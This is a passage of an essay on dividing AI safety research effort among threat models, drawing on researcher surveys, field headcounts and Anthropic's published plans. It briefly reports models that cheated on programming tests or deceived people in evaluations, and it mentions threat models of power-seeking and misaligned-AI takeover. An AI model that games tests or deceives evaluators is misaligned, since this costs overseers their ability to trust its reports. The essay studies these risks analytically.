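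Such conflicts make splitting the budget less attractive. Suppose a method for reducing hallucination prevents 4 units of harm from false answers, but adds 20 units of harm if competent misaligned systems are a real danger. Someone with a 5% credence in that danger expects a net gain of 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 3 units, while someone with a 40% credence expects a net loss of 4 units. If each controls half the budget, one may fund the method while the other pays to undo its effects.

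They could do better by making a deal. If a countermeasure removes the added danger at a loss of 2 units, both expect a net gain of 2 units from using it with the method. The first person would prefer to skip the countermeasure, but may accept it to avoid a fight. In this example the two have to agree on what the method does but not on the probability of the danger, so measurements of the kind Jha and colleagues want would be useful to both.

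### What researchers are worried about

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers about five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Individuals often disagreed sharply, but on average they rated the five about equally plausible. Two camps as far apart as the ones above could produce the same average. More recent surveys differ in their questions and in the groups they cover, so their results are hard to compare.

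The largest of these surveys is by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and job losses at 7.1%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control.

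O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to what they see as AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It does show that existential risk was not most AI researchers' main worry in 2024. But respondents could give only one worry and were not asked how likely or how bad it was. A researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could still have answered "misinformation" because it is happening now. So the 3% can't serve as a weight in the rule, and it isn't a reason to give existential risk 3% of the money.

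People who work on existential risk disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 responses from February 2026. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Respondents also rated whether the community should spend more or less on various risks, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for the risk that people use AI to seize power and −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI.

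Although respondents were very worried about the future, overall they leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. This can be reasonable under the rule, since a threat with a large weight may already have more than its share of the effort. One respondent said that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

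A commenter also suggested that the question's wording led some people to imagine a larger budget and vote to increase everything, while others imagined a fixed budget and had to vote to cut something. If so, an average of −0.14 is too small to mean much. The +0.78 is stronger evidence, since 43 of the 59 wanted more work on human takeovers. However, several talks and popular memos at the summit had emphasised that risk, and some people answered after reading the memos.

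O'Brien and colleagues asked about research areas rather than threats. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. The survey listed 105 areas, and participants rated areas in the fields they knew for importance and tractability, each on a five-point scale. The importance rating covered whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm exceeding 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating covered what the $10 million could achieve over two years. Each area's "promise" score, out of 25, was the product of its two average ratings.

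Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour scored 20.19. These rankings are fragile, because only three or four people rated each of those areas and participants may have favoured their own specialities. The score for detecting hidden abilities, 18.59, has better support because 16 people rated that area.

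Promise scores are too close together to serve as the weights in the logarithmic rule, although those weights are also products that include tractability. The area in fifteenth place scored 17, so the rule would give the top area only 25% more money than that one. "Strongly agree" that a problem is important counts as 5 and "agree" counts as 4, although somebody who strongly agrees may think the problem a hundred times as important as somebody who agrees does. To use the rule, surveyors would have to ask for probabilities and amounts of harm.

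### Where the people and money are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For each organisation, he counted people from its website, LinkedIn page and publications, then made an intuitive guess. He put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40 and Google DeepMind's at 30. Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one inferred from his past revisions that he might be missing a third to a half of the field.

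Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting models until they behave better. This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 600 unless the two counts cover different people. Arb Research included company teams that train models for release, while McAleese tried to count people who work full time on safety research, so someone who trains a chatbot to be polite and honest might be in one count and not the other. Both counts are small, and Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading AI companies.

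The review's figures for smaller areas suggest that effort is divided very unevenly. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering the inner workings of models, and 5 to 50 on "control", which means getting useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned. For interactions among several AI systems, it estimates about 10 people on theory and 10 to 15 on practical tools. Yet in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, every area of research on such interactions ranked in the top 30 of 105. The subject looks neglected, although neither source is precise and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

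Neither count can show whether the field follows the rule, because both group people by method or organisation rather than by threat model. Someone who reverse-engineers models might be looking for deception, bias or hidden knowledge about weapons. Comparing the field's effort with its beliefs would require asking each team which threats its work is meant to reduce, and by how much.

The funding figures are even less complete. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, in a call for proposals that closed in April 2025. That averages less than $2 million per area, about a fifth of the $10 million their participants had in mind when they judged tractability. If eight important areas really can't make much progress on $10 million, an even split would do little for them. But a foundation need not divide its money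 equally, and companies pay for much of the work themselves.

### Anthropic's portfolio in 2023 and 2026

One developer has publicly described its research as a portfolio. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty of making advanced AI safe into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
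- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic planned to concentrate on the intermediate scenarios, where it expected safety research to make the most difference. Some researchers work where the odds are close to even for the same reason. In the pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic would try to prove that safety methods don't work and persuade the world to stop developing dangerous AI. It also gave high priority to finding out which scenario was real. A field with two camps should do the same if the answer would change how it divides its effort.

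The statement includes an unusually clear example of acceptance. Because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should always act on the assumption that it "may be in such a scenario" unless it had enough evidence that it was not. It gave no probabilities, and did not say what share of its effort each scenario should get or how much evidence would be enough.

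The scenarios also call for conflicting actions. Anthropic trains frontier models partly because it thinks many safety problems can be studied only in large models. In an optimistic scenario, this does little harm. In a pessimistic one, each more capable model brings the danger closer, and a company that trains such models so that it can warn about the danger may be increasing it. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict and called its decisions "a balancing act". A portfolio works less well when its parts interfere with one another, as they may here.

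Two of the company's senior researchers have since published personal views that show how opinion there has moved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger recalled the probabilities he gave in early 2024 to three ways that training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He had put 5–10% on misalignment from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He had put 10–15% on later training bringing out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% on training for long tasks in the real world, which might reward a model for seeking power. He now puts the first estimate at 1–5%, because larger text predictors have not turned into agents with goals of their own.

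Hubinger did not use the logarithmic rule, but applying it to his figures shows how it would respond to evidence. If we take the middle of each range and assume that the three threats are equally severe and tractable, the rule would have given text prediction about 18% of the effort in 2024. Lowering that threat's probability to 3% and leaving the others unchanged would cut its share to 8%. Most of the freed effort would go to long tasks, whose share would rise from 53% to 59%. Hubinger still considers long tasks the most worrying threat, and says researchers have hardly encountered it yet because developers have done little training on such tasks.

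Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), is more optimistic. He was nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations. Later models behaved much better, and simple changes to training were very effective. But both he and Hubinger think that aligning systems far more capable than people is unsolved, and that AI should eventually do much of the research on it. They differ about what people should do in the meantime. Leike says the job is to build an AI researcher that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Hubinger supports that plan but wants people to work on the hardest problems now, since the AI researcher may itself need aligning and there may not be enough time to solve those problems later. Two people who assign similar probabilities to the risks could easily disagree about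 what to work on now.

Anthropic now arranges its public plans differently. Its *Risk Report* (2026) is organised by threat model, beginning with sabotage by the company's own models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as revised on 19 October 2026, groups its goals, most of which have deadlines, under headings such as security, safeguards and policy. The company wants AI to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help by January 2027, and aims to make its systems much harder to break into by July 2027. It also plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why it has not. In 2023 it mentioned halting progress only for scenarios close to the pessimistic one, whereas the new proposals are a response to how fast AI may automate its own development.

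The roadmap currently has no goal for alignment research. Anthropic retired the previous one, which concerned keeping its models faithful to their published constitution, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It had carried out much of that goal, and one of the checks it tried had found nothing that existing reviews missed. The roadmap covers only some of the company's highest priorities, chosen partly because public deadlines help departments work together, so the gap doesn't mean that alignment research has stopped. But the roadmap doesn't mention the three scenarios or cover how the company now divides its effort between easy and hard ones.
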